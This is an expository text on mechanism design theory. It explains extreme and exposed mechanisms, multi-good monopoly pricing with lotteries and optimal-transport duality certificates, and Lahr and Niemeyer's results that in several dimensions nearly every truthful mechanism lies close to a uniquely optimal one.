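Suppose a buyer values the good at 1 or 3 with equal probability, and everyone knows she has only 2 to spend. A price of 1 earns 1, because both types buy. A price of 2 also earns 1, because only the high type buys. A price of 3 would earn 1.5, but the buyer cannot pay it. Now suppose the seller offers two options: a 50% chance of the good for ½, or the good for certain for 2. The low type is willing to buy the 50% chance, which is worth exactly ½ to her. The high type gains 1 from either option and is willing to take the good for certain. Expected revenue is ½ × ½ + ½ × 2 = 1.25.

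This menu is an equal mixture of the prices 1 and 3, with each type paying her average payment under the mixture. It beats every affordable posted price. The rule that mixing never helps still holds, because the seller cannot use the price of 3 by itself. The menu is an extreme point of the set of mechanisms that respect the budget. The budget adds one constraint, on what the high type pays, so by Winkler's theorem the seller never needs to combine more than two posted prices. Lahr and Niemeyer similarly observe that a ceiling on the price can make a third menu item necessary.

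Bauch and colleagues derive the corresponding bound for probability distributions. Under n constraints on averages, an extreme distribution has at most n + 1 possible outcomes, so a random price with a fixed mean needs only two possible values.

Winkler's theorem also explains the two-threshold rule for a public project whose cost the designer must cover on average. Without the budget constraint, an extreme rule carries out the project for certain if the agents' signals lie in some region and abandons it otherwise. Raising a signal never moves the agents out of the region. With the budget constraint, the rule is a mixture of two such rules. Yang and Yang prove that one rule's region always contains the other's, so the mixture involves only three different probabilities, rather than the four possible if the regions only partly overlapped. With m constraints, nesting reduces the maximum number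 of different probabilities from 2^(m+1) to m + 2.

### Whether a shorter list would do

Lahr and Niemeyer call a set of mechanisms a candidate set if it contains an optimal mechanism for every objective and belief the designer might have. The extreme points form a candidate set. Any smaller candidate set must still include every exposed point, which is a mechanism that is the only optimum for some linear objective.

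An exposed point is the only optimum for some linear objective. It must be extreme, because if an optimal mechanism is a mixture, the mechanisms in the mixture are optimal too. But an extreme point need not be exposed. *Hausdorff Dimension of the Set of Extreme Points* (2026) gives the example of a square with a half-disk attached to its top side. The point where the right side of the square meets the curve is extreme. It is not exposed, because a linear objective is highest there only if it ranks points by how far right they are, and then every point on the right side of the square is equally good. Points slightly further along the curve are exposed, and some are arbitrarily close to the meeting point.

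Every extreme point of a compact convex set has exposed points arbitrarily close to it, by Straszewicz's theorem. In ordinary space, the proof uses the fact that a point of the set farthest from some centre is exposed, because the set lies inside the ball around that centre through the point, and the plane that touches the ball at the point meets the ball nowhere else. Take any extreme point e. Since e is not a mixture of points far from it, a plane can cut off a small piece of the set around e. A large enough ball, centred far away on the other side of the plane, contains the rest of the set but not e. The point of the set farthest from the ball's centre therefore lies in the small piece, close to e, and is exposed. Klee extended the theorem to the infinite-dimensional spaces that mechanisms require, as *Extreme points of matrix convex sets and their spanning properties* (2024) notes.

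So the extreme points are essentially the smallest list that works for every objective. A designer could drop at most those that are not exposed but are limits of exposed points. For increasing functions there are none to drop, because Yang and Yang show that every extreme point is exposed. With one buyer, for example, suppose values are uniform and a government gains t − p from giving the good to a buyer with value t, perhaps because the good costs p to produce. Its only optimal rule, apart from what happens at t = p, is to allocate the good exactly when t exceeds p.

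A designer whose objective is known might need to consider fewer mechanisms. A seller who wants to maximize revenue can discard the rules that never sell the good or always give it away. But she cannot discard any price p strictly between 0 and 1, because if values are uniform on a short enough interval starting at p, p is the only price that maximizes revenue.

For one good and one buyer, a single number is enough to identify any extreme point. Other problems can require the designer to specify much more. Even when the list of extreme points is finite, it can be very long, since a cube in 27 dimensions has 134,217,728 corners. In the public-project problem, the designer has to specify a whole region of signals, although she knows that the rule is yes-or-no and that higher signals favour the project. With several goods, or several agents competing for one good, the extreme points can also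 include lotteries. If the extreme points come close to nearly every truthful mechanism, knowing that the optimum is extreme rules out almost nothing, and by Straszewicz's theorem no much smaller list can contain an optimal mechanism for every objective.

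## Why does a second good destroy the formula, even with one buyer?

A seller with one good and one buyer posts a single price. If she has a second good to sell, the buyer's type becomes a pair (x, y), the buyer's values for the first and second goods. These values are additive, so having both goods is worth x + y to the buyer. Even if x and y are independent, the seller generally can't maximize revenue by treating the goods as two separate problems and posting a price for each.

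Selling two goods as a bundle can earn more than pricing them separately. Suppose each value is independently 1 or 2 with equal probability. Separate prices earn at most 1 per good on average, or 2 in total. A price of 3 for the pair sells unless both values are 1, so it earns 3 × 3/4 = 2.25. *Multi-Item Mechanisms* (Gonczarowski, 2023) lists this case with others whose unique best menus take different forms. If each value is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the seller should charge 1 for each good. If each value is equally likely to be 0, 1 or 2, she should charge 2 for either good and 3 for both. Economists have no formula like Myerson's that covers all these cases. According to *Optimal Multi-Item Auctions with I.I.D. Values* (Liu, Liu and Wang, 2026), exact solutions exist only for highly structured distributions.

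### Truthful mechanisms as convex functions

Each offer on the seller's menu consists of a chance q₁ of getting the first good, a chance q₂ of getting the second, and a price p. A buyer who values the goods at x and y gets a surplus of q₁x + q₂y − p from it, which is a plane when plotted against x and y. She picks the offer that gives her the most surplus, so her surplus S(x, y) is the maximum of these planes and is therefore convex. Its slope in x is her chance of getting the first good, and its slope in y is her chance of getting the second, so both lie between 0 and 1.

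The converse also holds. Any convex S with slopes between 0 and 1, and S = 0 at the lowest type, comes from a truthful mechanism. The slopes give the allocation, and the price is whatever remains of the buyer's value after she has received S. The seller's problem, as Kleiner and Manelli (2019), in *Strong Duality in Monopoly Pricing*, state it, is to choose the S that maximises the average of

x·∂S/∂x + y·∂S/∂y − S.

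With one good, the convexity of S is equivalent to Myerson's monotonicity requirement, because a function of one variable is convex exactly when its slope increases. With two goods, the two allocation rules must be the partial derivatives of the same function, which is a much stronger requirement.

Suppose values lie between 0 and 1 and the seller wants to give both goods to every buyer with x ≥ 1/2 and nothing to anyone else. No price for the pair produces this allocation, even though raising a buyer's value for a good never lowers the buyer's chance of getting it. A buyer with values (1/2, 0) would pay at most 1/2, and at that price a buyer with values (0, 1) would buy too. The seller cannot choose the allocation one type at a time, because what she gives to one type limits what she can give to types with very different values.

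The one-good argument also relied on knowing which lies constrain the seller, namely reports slightly below the true value. With two goods, each type is a pair of values, and pairs have no natural order. The type (0.9, 0.1) is neither above nor below (0.1, 0.9), and a buyer at (0.8, 0.8) could understate either value or both. Which of these lies constrain the seller depends on the menu she is trying to find.

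Economists have proposed several definitions of a virtual value for this setting. But Chen and Gui (2025), in *A Tale of Two Monopolies*, point out that revenue generally cannot be written as the allocation times a virtual value computed in advance. One known formula of that kind contains an auxiliary function that depends on the optimal mechanism.

### Two goods with uniform values

Let the buyer's values for the two goods, x and y, be independent and uniform on [0, 1]. Selling the goods separately at 1/2 each earns 0.500. If the seller offers only the pair, at a price p ≤ 1, it sells with probability 1 − p²/2. The best such price is √(2/3), about 0.816, which earns 0.544. The optimal menu, which Manelli and Vincent found, offers either good for 2/3 and both for (4 − √2)/3, about 0.862. The buyer then takes a single good with probability of about 13% and both with probability of about 54%,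 so expected revenue is about 0.549.

The price of 2/3 comes from a short calculation. Let a be the price of the first good alone and a + h the price of the pair. A buyer takes the first good alone if x is at least a and y is at most h. If the seller raises a by a small amount ε and leaves the price of the pair unchanged, three things happen.

- The buyers who still take the first good alone, a share (1 − a)h, each pay ε more.
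- A share hε, with x just above a, stop buying, and the seller loses a on each.
- A share (1 − a)ε, with y just below h, switch to the pair and pay h more.

The total change is ε·h·(2 − 3a), which is zero at a = 2/3. If no buyers switched to the pair, the change would be ε·h·(1 − 2a), and the best price would be 1/2, as in a separate sale. The optimal menu charges more than this for a single good because the higher price leads some buyers to choose the pair instead. A similar calculation, for a small rise in all prices together, gives the price of the pair.

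So no small change in these prices raises revenue. A longer menu that includes lotteries wouldn't earn more for this distribution either, but proving that takes a different kind of argument.

### What a lottery can add

Now let x be uniform on [4, 16] and y uniform on [4, 7], again independently. If the goods are sold separately, the best prices are 8 for the first and 4 for the second, which always sells at that price. Together they earn 9.33 on average. If the goods are sold only as a bundle, the best price is about 10.91, which earns 9.63 on average.

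Daskalakis and colleagues prove that the optimal menu consists of two offers:

- both goods for 12;
- the second good for certain, and the first with probability 50%, for 8.

The menu earns 9.78. Two thirds of buyers have x above 8 and take both goods. Of the others, two thirds take the lottery and the rest buy nothing.

With separate prices, the seller in effect offers the second good for 4 or both for 12. Buyers with x below 8 get only the second good, although the first is worth at least 4 to each of them. If the seller lowered the first good's price to reach them, buyers with higher values would pay less too. The lottery instead adds a chance c of the first good to the cheaper offer and raises that offer's price to 4 + 8c. Buyers with x above 8 still prefer both goods for 12, because moving up from the lottery costs them 8(1 − c) and the extra 1 − c chance of the first good is worth more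 than that to them.

Buyers with x below 8 would rather not pay 8c for the added chance. Those with a high enough y buy anyway. For c up to 3/4, a fraction 1 − 2c/3 of this group still buys, so the seller earns

(4 + 8c)(1 − 2c/3)

per buyer in the group. This is 4 at c = 0 and rises to its peak of 5.33 at c = 1/2. At c = 1, where the menu offers only the pair for 12, the group brings in 4.50 per buyer.

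With one good, changing the chance in a middle offer did not change who bought it, so one of the two extremes was always at least as good. With two goods, a buyer's decision to stay depends on y as well as x. A larger c raises the price but drives away more buyers, and the best c lies strictly between 0 and 1.

However, the lottery raises revenue by less than 1%. Without it, the best prices are about 5.50 for the second good alone and 11.94 for the pair, and the seller earns 9.70. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) nonetheless describes lotteries as the general case for a single buyer with additive values.

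### Revenue as a set of weights

To prove that a menu beats every alternative, including infinitely long ones, Daskalakis and colleagues first rewrite revenue so that it contains only S and none of its slopes. With one good and a value uniform on [0, 1], integration by parts turns expected revenue into

S(1) − 2∫₀¹ S(t) dt.

For a posted price p, S(1) is 1 − p and the integral is (1 − p)²/2, so the expression gives the correct revenue, p(1 − p). With two goods with uniform values, revenue is the average of S along the edge x = 1, plus its average along the edge y = 1, minus three times its average over the whole square.

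For a general density f on a rectangle of types, the same step assigns the following weights to the values of S:

- inside the rectangle, a density of −(x·∂f/∂x + y·∂f/∂y + 3f);
- on an edge where one value is at its maximum b, a density of b·f;
- on an edge where one value is at its minimum a, a density of −a·f;
- at the lowest type, a weight of +1.

Daskalakis and colleagues call these weights the transformed measure, μ. The weights add up to zero, and expected revenue is the sum of S times the weight over all types. The weight on a group of types measures how revenue would change if the seller left those types slightly more surplus.

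In the uniform case, the weights are positive on the two upper edges and negative inside, so the seller wants S to be high on those edges and low everywhere else. She can't fully achieve both, because the slopes of S are at most 1, which limits how fast S can rise toward the edges.

### Transport plans as certificates

We can picture the positive weights as piles of earth and the negative weights as holes of the same total volume. A plan fills the holes with earth from the piles, and moving a unit from (x, y) to (x′, y′) costs |x − x′| + |y − y′|. Since S has slopes of at most 1, S at the pile exceeds S at the hole by at most this cost. Adding up all the shipments shows that revenue is at most the plan's total cost. This bound holds for every truthful mechanism, so the cost of any plan that fills the holes is an upper bound on what the seller can earn.

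Before shipping, the planner may also rearrange the earth for free in two ways. She can move it towards higher values, and she can split a pile and spread the pieces without moving their centre of mass. Because S is increasing and convex, neither step can lower the weighted total of S, so the cost of shipping the rearranged earth is still an upper bound.

The duality theorem says that the lowest ceiling is exact. The cheapest plan costs precisely as much as the best mechanism earns:

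maximum of ∫ S dμ = minimum transport cost.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved this with a long argument from optimal transport theory, and Kleiner and Manelli later derived it in a few pages from linear programming. It follows that every optimal mechanism has a certificate. If a plan's cost equals a menu's revenue, both must be optimal, so there is no need to examine any other menu.

For two uniform goods, the certificate treats each group of buyers separately.

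- Among types that buy nothing, the pile of 1 at the origin exactly fills the holes, since these types make up a third of the square and the holes are three units deep. Pushing earth upwards is free.
- Among types that buy only the first good, the planner moves earth from the edge x = 1 straight to the left. The group is 1/3 wide, so the edge holds just enough earth, and the average distance is 1/6. Types that buy only the second good work the same way, with earth moving down. These two groups together cost about 0.065.
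- Among types that buy both, the earth moves left and down, at a cost of about 0.484.

The total is 0.549, which equals the menu's revenue, so no lottery can improve on the menu. In the plan, 2/3 is also the only price at which the piles and holes balance among the buyers of a single good.

For the values on [4, 16] and [4, 7], the planner also needs the free spreading. The region of types that choose the lottery has holes along its left edge, at x = 4, and earth along its top edge. Shipping earth sideways would make the ceiling too high, because it costs 1 per unit of distance while S falls by only 1/2, the chance of getting the first good. The planner instead spreads some of the earth along the top edge, moving part of it into the corner (4, 7) and keeping the centre of mass fixed. This spreading is free and adds no slack, since S is a flat plane over all the types that choose the same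 offer. She then ships the earth in the corner straight down to the holes, a direction in which S falls by 1 per unit of distance, matching the shipping cost.

Earlier duality methods did not allow for such spreading, because they dropped the requirement that S be convex. Daskalakis and colleagues point out that these methods fail in this example. Without that requirement, the seller's problem has a solution that earns more than any truthful mechanism can.

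### A check on a menu, with no formula behind it

With one good whose value is uniform on [0, 1], there is a pile of earth of size 1 at each end and a hole of depth 2 between them. The pile at 1 moves down an average distance of 1/4 to fill the upper half of the hole, and the pile at 0 moves up to fill the lower half at no cost. The total transport cost is therefore 1/4, which equals the expected revenue from a price of 1/2. For a value t above 1/2, the amount of earth that passes t on its way down is 2t − 1, which is the virtual value at t.

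Daskalakis and colleagues show that for every regular distribution, the virtual value multiplied by the density gives the amount of mass to move past each point. Mass moves down where the virtual value is positive and up where it is negative. If the virtual value is not increasing, ironing determines how to spread the mass first. Myerson's formula is therefore a transport plan that we can write down before knowing the price. This works because the mass moves along a single line, where there is only one route between any two points.

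With two goods, the planner has to choose whether to move earth left, down or both, and she may have to spread it first. The right choice depends on the menu, because the menu determines which types take which offer. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that a finite menu is optimal if and only if the weights satisfy a balance condition within each group of types that choose the same offer. Applying this test requires a candidate menu, and Chen and Gui write that there is "no general recipe available" for finding an optimum through this duality. Daskalakis and colleagues found the menus in the two examples by working backwards from the theorem.

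Researchers have solved particular families of distributions exactly. Thirumulanathan, Sundaresan and Narahari (2016), in *Optimal Mechanisms for Selling Two Items to a Single Buyer*, solve the problem for values uniform on any rectangle. The best menu has one of eight structures, each with at most four options, some of which may be lotteries. So even the simplest two-good distributions need a list of cases and rules for choosing among them, whereas one good needs only a price. Giannakopoulos and Hahn (2026), in *On the Power of Determinism in Multi-Item Auctions*, still describe the maximum revenue from several goods as "generally elusive", even with a single bidder.

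### A best menu with infinitely many offers

For two goods, Daskalakis and colleagues also give a procedure that finds the optimal mechanism when the distribution meets certain conditions. In one application, the values are independent and each follows the Beta(1, 2) distribution, with densities 2(1 − x) and 2(1 − y) on [0, 1], so low values are more common than high ones.

The procedure starts by looking for the boundary between types that buy nothing and types that buy something. Fix x and go down from the top edge until the weights passed so far add up to zero. In this example, that happens at

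y = (2 − 3x)/(4 − 5x).

With uniform values, the boundary is at y = 2/3, the price of the second good alone, for every x. Here the boundary falls at an increasing rate as x rises. The buyer's surplus is zero along the boundary. If she gets the second good for certain, a small increase in x lowers the boundary by that increase times her chance of getting the first good. The steepness of the curve therefore equals that chance. Because the steepness changes all along the curve, each x needs its own lottery.

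The optimal menu follows from this.

- A buyer with x below about 0.062 whose y is above the curve gets the second good for certain and the first with probability 2/(4 − 5x)². She pays (2 − 3x)/(4 − 5x) + 2x/(4 − 5x)².
- A buyer with y below about 0.062 whose x is high enough gets the same terms with the goods exchanged.
- If both values are above 0.062 and add up to at least 0.5535, the buyer gets both goods for about 0.5535.
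- All other buyers get nothing and pay nothing.

The menu contains a continuum of lotteries, and no finite menu yields as much revenue. Daskalakis and colleagues prove that every optimal mechanism gives the buyer the same surplus function, so they all offer infinitely many lotteries.

The mechanism is simpler than its infinite menu suggests. A few lines of algebra describe it completely, except for two numbers that one can compute to any accuracy. The lotteries also differ very little, with a chance of getting the less valued good between 12.5% and about 14.7% and prices between 0.500 and 0.501. About 6% of buyers choose a lottery. The menu earns about 0.3311, compared with 0.3309 from the best single price for the pair. The infinite menu matters mainly because it shows that no rule of the form "offer these few bundles and compute their prices" can be exactly optimal for every distribution.

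Chen and Gui extend this curve to all symmetric two-good distributions that satisfy a regularity condition, whether or not the values are independent. The curve's shape determines the form of the menu. If the curve never falls and crosses the diagonal once, the seller needs no lotteries. If it falls and bends as in the Beta example, she may need infinitely many. If it bends the other way, following it would give a buyer with a higher x a smaller chance of the first good, so the mechanism would not be truthful. The seller then has to merge the lotteries, much as ironing merges bids, and at most three offers remain besides buying nothing.

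This comes closer to a general formula than the duality theorem does, because the seller can compute the curve directly from the distribution. But it covers only two goods with symmetric distributions, and the seller must still find the cutoffs between offers. If the curve's bend changes direction several times, finding the cutoffs becomes a separate optimisation problem.

### Strictly convex costs

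First-order conditions do characterise the optimum in a closely related problem that Jean-Charles Rochet and Philippe Choné studied in 1998. The seller chooses what quantities or qualities to produce, and her costs are strictly convex, meaning each further unit costs more than the last. Her profit is therefore a strictly concave function of S. The average of two different mechanisms earns more than the average of their profits, so there is only one optimum, and a mechanism that no small change improves must be that optimum.

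The seller in the earlier examples can be seen as having zero cost for up to one unit of each good and infinite cost beyond that. Daskalakis and colleagues explain that this cost function is convex but not strictly convex, and that it jumps. These properties make first-order conditions much less useful, so they turned to duality.

Even strict convexity does not produce a short formula. S must still be convex, which can force the seller to give the same product to whole groups of types, and she does not know the shapes of these groups in advance. In Rochet and Choné's main example, types are spread over a square. Twenty-five years after the original paper, McCann and Zhang (2023) reduced the solution of this example to a free boundary problem, in which one must find both the curves that separate groups of buyers and the function that holds between them. In doing so, they gave the first analytical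 description of a market segment that earlier work had overlooked.

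## How many different mechanisms can be optimal when types have several dimensions?

The best menus for two goods range from a single price for the pair to a continuum of lotteries. The best mechanisms for one good share a common form, so a designer knows where to look whatever the distribution. Lahr and Niemeyer prove that there is no such form for two or more goods. Every truthful mechanism with voluntary participation has a mechanism arbitrarily close to it that is the only optimum for some distribution.

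### Ruling out mechanisms without knowing the distribution

A seller who knows nothing about the distribution can still reject a mechanism as dominated if another truthful mechanism collects at least as much from every type and more from some. This test is weak. For example, a price of 0.6 collects more than a price of 0.5 from a buyer with value 0.7 but nothing from a buyer with value 0.55, so neither price dominates the other.

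In 2007 Manelli and Vincent proved that every undominated mechanism for selling several goods maximises expected revenue for some distribution of values. Roughly, the payments that truthful mechanisms can collect from different types form a convex set, and an undominated mechanism lies on its outer edge, where it maximises some weighted sum of the payments with no negative weights. Scaled to add up to 1, the weights are a probability distribution over types. Manelli and Vincent later published a corrigendum, *Multidimensional mechanism design* (2012). Lahr and Niemeyer extend the theorem to other objectives and to problems without money.

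A mechanism for selling two goods, with values x and y between 0 and 1, is undominated if buyers with values near (0, 0) get nothing and any buyer whose value for a good is 1 strictly prefers options that include that good for certain. The proof compares the buyer's surplus S with the surplus S′ under a mechanism that supposedly dominates this one. It uses the difference D = S′ − S and the payment formula x·∂S/∂x + y·∂S/∂y − S.

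- Along a ray from the origin, the payment determines how fast S, divided by the distance from the origin, grows. Since S′ goes with higher payments, D divided by that distance never falls along the ray. It starts at zero or above, so D is never negative.
- A buyer at (1, 1) already gets both goods for certain, so leaving this buyer more surplus would mean charging less. Hence D = 0 at (1, 1).
- On the edge x = 1, the buyer already gets the first good for certain, so any extra payment has to come from changes in the second good. By the same reasoning as before, D/y never falls along this edge. It ends at 0 and is never negative, so D = 0 on the whole edge, and likewise on the edge y = 1.
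- Every ray from the origin ends on one of these two edges. D is therefore zero everywhere, and the two mechanisms are the same.

The requirement on the edges matters. Suppose a mechanism gives the buyer the first good with probability (3x + y)/4 and the second with probability (x + 3y)/4. It gives nothing at (0, 0) and both goods at (1, 1), but a buyer at (1, 0) gets the first good with only 75% probability. Lahr and Niemeyer change this mechanism by adding ε(x² + y²)(x − y)² to the buyer's surplus, which keeps it truthful if ε is small. Each payment rises by three times the added surplus. Every buyer with x ≠ y pays more and nobody pays less, so the original mechanism is not optimal for any distribution that gives all types positive density.

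Still, domination excludes very little. We can describe any truthful mechanism by a convex function P(q₁, q₂), the price of getting the goods with chances q₁ and q₂. Replace P with

(1 − 2ε)·P(q₁, q₂) + ε·(q₁ + q₂).

Increasing the probability of receiving either good now costs between ε and 1 − ε per unit of probability. Buyers who value each good below ε therefore buy nothing, and anyone who values a good above 1 − ε buys it for certain. The new mechanism is undominated, and for small ε it gives almost all types nearly the same outcome as the old one. So every truthful mechanism with voluntary participation is close to one that is optimal for some distribution of types.

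This does not yet show that a designer needs a long list of mechanisms, because many mechanisms can be optimal for the same distribution. Börgers, Li and Wang (2024), in *Undominated Mechanisms*, show that with one good, the undominated mechanisms are exactly the random posted prices. All of them are optimal under a distribution for which every price yields the same expected revenue. But a seller never needs a random price, since a fixed one does as well. The mechanisms she must keep are those that are uniquely optimal for some belief. Lahr and Niemeyer call these strongly rationalizable, and they call a mechanism weakly rationalizable if it is optimal for some belief, possibly tied with others.

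### Menus as shapes

A strongly rationalizable mechanism has to be extreme, so the next step is to find the extreme mechanisms. Manelli and Vincent's algebraic test checks whether a system of linear equations built from the mechanism has a unique solution. Lahr and Niemeyer found a more visual test by looking at menus instead of mechanisms.

With one good, a menu option is a point in the plane, whose coordinates are the chance of getting the good and the payment. With two goods, it is a point in three-dimensional space. Adding mixtures of existing options to a menu changes nothing, because no buyer strictly prefers a mixture to the best option in it. We can therefore treat the menu as a convex shape whose corners include the offers that buyers choose.

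The average of two shapes is the set of midpoints between any point of one and any point of the other. If each point gives a chance of getting the item and a payment, a posted price of 1/4 is the line segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1/4), and a price of 1/2 is the segment from (0, 0) to (1, 1/2). Their average is a parallelogram with corners at (0, 0), (1/2, 1/8), (1/2, 1/4) and (1, 3/8). Nobody pays 1/4 for a chance that is also available for 1/8, which leaves the same three offers that a coin toss between the two prices produces.

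Averaging two menus means taking every midpoint between a point in one and a point in the other. A buyer's payoff from a midpoint is the average of the payoffs from those two points, so the buyer's favourite point in the averaged menu is the midpoint of the favourites in the original two. Lahr and Niemeyer prove that truthful mechanisms correspond one to one with menus, once each menu also includes every point that no type would prefer, and that mixing mechanisms corresponds to averaging menus. An extreme mechanism is therefore one whose menu is not the average of two different menus.

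### Why polygons come apart and most polyhedra do not

Without the limits on chances and payments, every shape is the average of a slightly larger and a slightly smaller copy of itself. The mathematician David Gale, who began the study of this subject in 1954, called a shape indecomposable if the only shapes that average to it are scaled or shifted copies of itself.

A square is decomposable because one with sides of length 1 is the average of a rectangle 0.8 wide and 1 high and another 1.2 wide and 1 high. The same method works for any polygon with four or more sides. Sliding one side outwards, parallel to itself, gives one shape, and sliding it inwards gives the other. The two neighbouring sides change length, but at least one side stays the same, so neither shape is a scaled copy of the original. A triangle has only the moved side and its two neighbours, so sliding a side just gives a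 larger or smaller triangle with the same proportions. In the plane, only points, line segments and triangles are indecomposable.

In three dimensions, a cube is likewise an average of boxes with different shapes, but an octahedron is an average only of scaled copies of itself. To see why, let a, b and c be the corners of one of its triangular faces, and suppose the octahedron is the average of two polyhedra. Their edges run parallel to the octahedron's, so the edges around the matching face of either polyhedron are r(a − b), s(b − c) and t(c − a) for some numbers r, s and t. These edges form a closed loop, so they add up to zero, which is possible only if r = s = t. Adjacent faces share an edge and therefore have the same factor, so the whole polyhedron is a scaled copy of the octahedron. The argument fails for a square face because opposite edges cancel in pairs, and each pair can have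 its own factor.

The argument works for any polyhedron with triangular faces, however many corners it has. Moving each of the cube's eight corners very slightly, so that no four lie in one plane, gives a polyhedron whose faces are all triangles. This polyhedron is therefore indecomposable, though it looks almost exactly like the cube. The same method fails in two dimensions, because an octagon with slightly displaced corners is still an octagon and therefore decomposable. A theorem that Shephard published in 1963 shows that, in three or more dimensions, indecomposable shapes can approximate every convex shape arbitrarily closely.

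Triangular faces are sufficient for indecomposability but not necessary. A pyramid with a square base is also indecomposable, as Lahr and Niemeyer mention in the first version of their paper.

When the mechanism sells goods, all buyers prefer higher chances of getting them and lower payments, so they choose only from part of the shape's surface, and the chain of triangles has to run through that part. The chain breaks if the buyers who choose one option separate the remaining types into two groups with no path between them. With one good, the types lie on a line, so this happens at every middle option. That is why the seller in the earlier example could adjust the half chance of the good without changing anything else. With two goods, the types fill a square, and there is usually a path around those buyers. If there isn't, the seller can split the option they choose into two nearly identical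 ones.

### Exhaustive mechanisms

The limits on chances and payments rule out some of the scaled and shifted copies. Suppose no option on a seller's menu gives more than a 90% chance of either good. The seller could then multiply every chance and price by 10/9. Her original mechanism is equivalent to running this enlarged one with probability 90% and selling nothing otherwise, so it is a mixture.

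Lahr and Niemeyer call a mechanism exhaustive if no scaling or shifting of its menu can make it touch a further limit while it still touches all the limits it touched before. Every extreme mechanism is exhaustive, but so are many others. When selling several goods, a mechanism is exhaustive if its menu includes the option of getting nothing and paying nothing, and an option that gives the buyer at least one good for certain. When the options are lotteries over alternatives and the menu has more than one option, a mechanism is exhaustive exactly when each alternative has probability zero in some option, so that the agent can rule out any one alternative.

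For types with two or more dimensions, the main results are these.

- Most exhaustive mechanisms are extreme (Theorem 2).
- An exhaustive mechanism with finitely many options is extreme if the options are in general position and no option's buyers separate the other types (Theorem 3). With two goods, general position means that no three options lie on a line and no four in a plane.
- Most exhaustive mechanisms are extreme and have uncountably many options (Theorem 4).

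"Most" has a topological meaning here. Mechanisms with the property come arbitrarily close to every exhaustive mechanism, and a mechanism has the property exactly when it meets countably many conditions, each of which still holds after any small enough change to the mechanism. In this sense, most real numbers are irrational. But some sets that contain most real numbers in this sense have a total length of zero, so "most" does not imply high probability.

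Theorem 3 shows that extreme mechanisms are common even among those with short menus. Suppose an exhaustive menu has five options, and the types that buy any one option don't separate the remaining types. Then a generic small change to the options makes the menu extreme, as long as it stays exhaustive. Manelli and Vincent had shown this only for menus with at most one more option than there are goods.

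The proof of Theorem 4 shows that a typical exhaustive mechanism is also continuous, so types with similar values get similar allocations. The optimal menu for the Beta distribution is an explicit example of an extreme mechanism with infinitely many options, but it is not continuous, because a buyer who crosses the boundary goes from getting nothing to getting the second good with certainty. Explicit examples of the typical kind seem hard to find. Most convex bodies in three or more dimensions are smooth and indecomposable, but Schneider writes in a 2014 textbook, quoted by Lahr and Niemeyer, "It appears that no concrete example of such a body is explicitly known." *Termination in Convex Sets of Distributions* (2017) also lists describing indecomposable bodies as an open problem in geometry, although indecomposability is easy to test for polyhedra.

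Exhaustiveness depends only on which limits on chances and payments the menu reaches. The incentive constraints narrow the extreme mechanisms much further in one dimension, to menus with a few options, but hardly at all in several dimensions. Lahr and Niemeyer take this as support for what economists already believed informally, that these problems are hard because nobody knows in advance which lies will constrain the designer.

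### Selling one good and selling two

An extreme mechanism might be optimal only for a designer with an unusual objective. For example, some extreme selling mechanisms minimise revenue. Theorem 5 therefore fixes the objective as expected revenue and varies only the seller's belief.

With one good, every strongly rationalizable mechanism is a posted price strictly between 0 and 1. With two or more goods, every truthful mechanism with voluntary participation has strongly rationalizable mechanisms arbitrarily close to it.

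The proof starts from any such mechanism and makes three small changes. The first, the adjustment to P described above, makes the mechanism undominated. The second alters the options, mainly their prices, to make the mechanism extreme while keeping it undominated. The third makes it the only optimum for some belief. Straszewicz's theorem guarantees a nearby mechanism that is the only optimum for some linear objective, but that objective might be unrelated to revenue. Lahr and Niemeyer therefore apply a version of the theorem to the payments alone, which is enough because the payments of an undominated selling mechanism determine its allocations.

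To see how different the two cases are, suppose the seller draws a price uniformly from [0, 1], so that a buyer with value t gets the good with probability t. Compare this with a fixed price p. The buyer's chance of getting the good differs by t below p and by 1 − t above it, which averages

p²/2 + (1 − p)²/2

over all types. This is smallest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4, so no posted price comes close to the random one. Now let the seller draw a separate random price for each of two goods. This mechanism is again a mixture, and no seller ever needs it. Yet by Theorem 5, some mechanism that differs from it as little as we like is the only optimum for some belief about the buyer.

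Mixtures can lie this close to extreme points because the set of mechanisms for a continuum of types has infinitely many dimensions, and in such sets the extreme points can come close to every point. In a triangle or a cube, by contrast, the extreme points are the corners, which are far from the centre. If the buyer has only finitely many possible types, the set of mechanisms has finitely many corners, and the list of these corners contains an optimal mechanism for every belief. Theorem 5 does not establish how fast that list grows as the number of types increases.

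For a continuum of types, the theorem implies that a family of mechanisms that contains its own limits cannot include a best mechanism for every belief unless it contains every truthful mechanism with voluntary participation. For example, the family of menus with at most 100 options contains its own limits. If it included a best menu for every belief, it would contain every strongly rationalizable mechanism, and therefore every limit of such mechanisms. By the theorem, those limits include every truthful mechanism with voluntary participation. Some of these have more than 100 options, so there is a belief for which the only best menu has more than 100.

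### Three alternatives and four

Neither goods nor money are essential to these results. Suppose head office has to choose a project and relies on a division manager who knows more about them. The manager may have any preferences over the projects and over lotteries between them. Head office values the projects as the manager does, except that it also bears costs that the manager ignores. One project, the neutral one, has the lowest such cost. (A lottery can also stand for a way of dividing a budget or working time between projects.)

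Head office should always offer the neutral project, because whenever the manager prefers it to everything else on the menu, head office does too. Theorem 6 describes the rest of the menu when head office has a unique best mechanism. With three projects, head office either imposes the neutral project or offers it alongside an option that excludes it and at most one further option. With four or more projects, every truthful mechanism that offers the neutral project and some option that excludes it has uniquely optimal mechanisms arbitrarily close to it.

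Theorem 7 shows the same contrast in veto bargaining, the case discussed earlier in which a proposer faces an agent who can insist on the status quo. With three alternatives, a uniquely optimal menu contains the status quo, the proposer's favourite and at most one other option. With four or more, every menu that contains the status quo and the proposer's favourite has uniquely optimal menus arbitrarily close to it.

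The change comes at four alternatives because a lottery over three takes two numbers to describe, which makes menus flat shapes, while a lottery over four takes three numbers. Scoring rules, which pay forecasters according to their stated beliefs and what happens, follow the same pattern. If the payments lie between 0 and 1 and the event either happens or doesn't, an extreme rule has at most three options. With three or more possible outcomes, the extreme rules are as varied as the other mechanisms discussed here. Lahr and Niemeyer think it unlikely that the best ones can be described explicitly for any broad class of objectives.

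In the problems without money, optimality still yields some predictions. For example, if head office did not offer the neutral project, an observer could conclude that its mechanism was not optimal. In the sale of several goods, an observer could not draw even this kind of conclusion, because every mechanism with voluntary participation is close to a uniquely optimal one.

### What a particular seller can conclude

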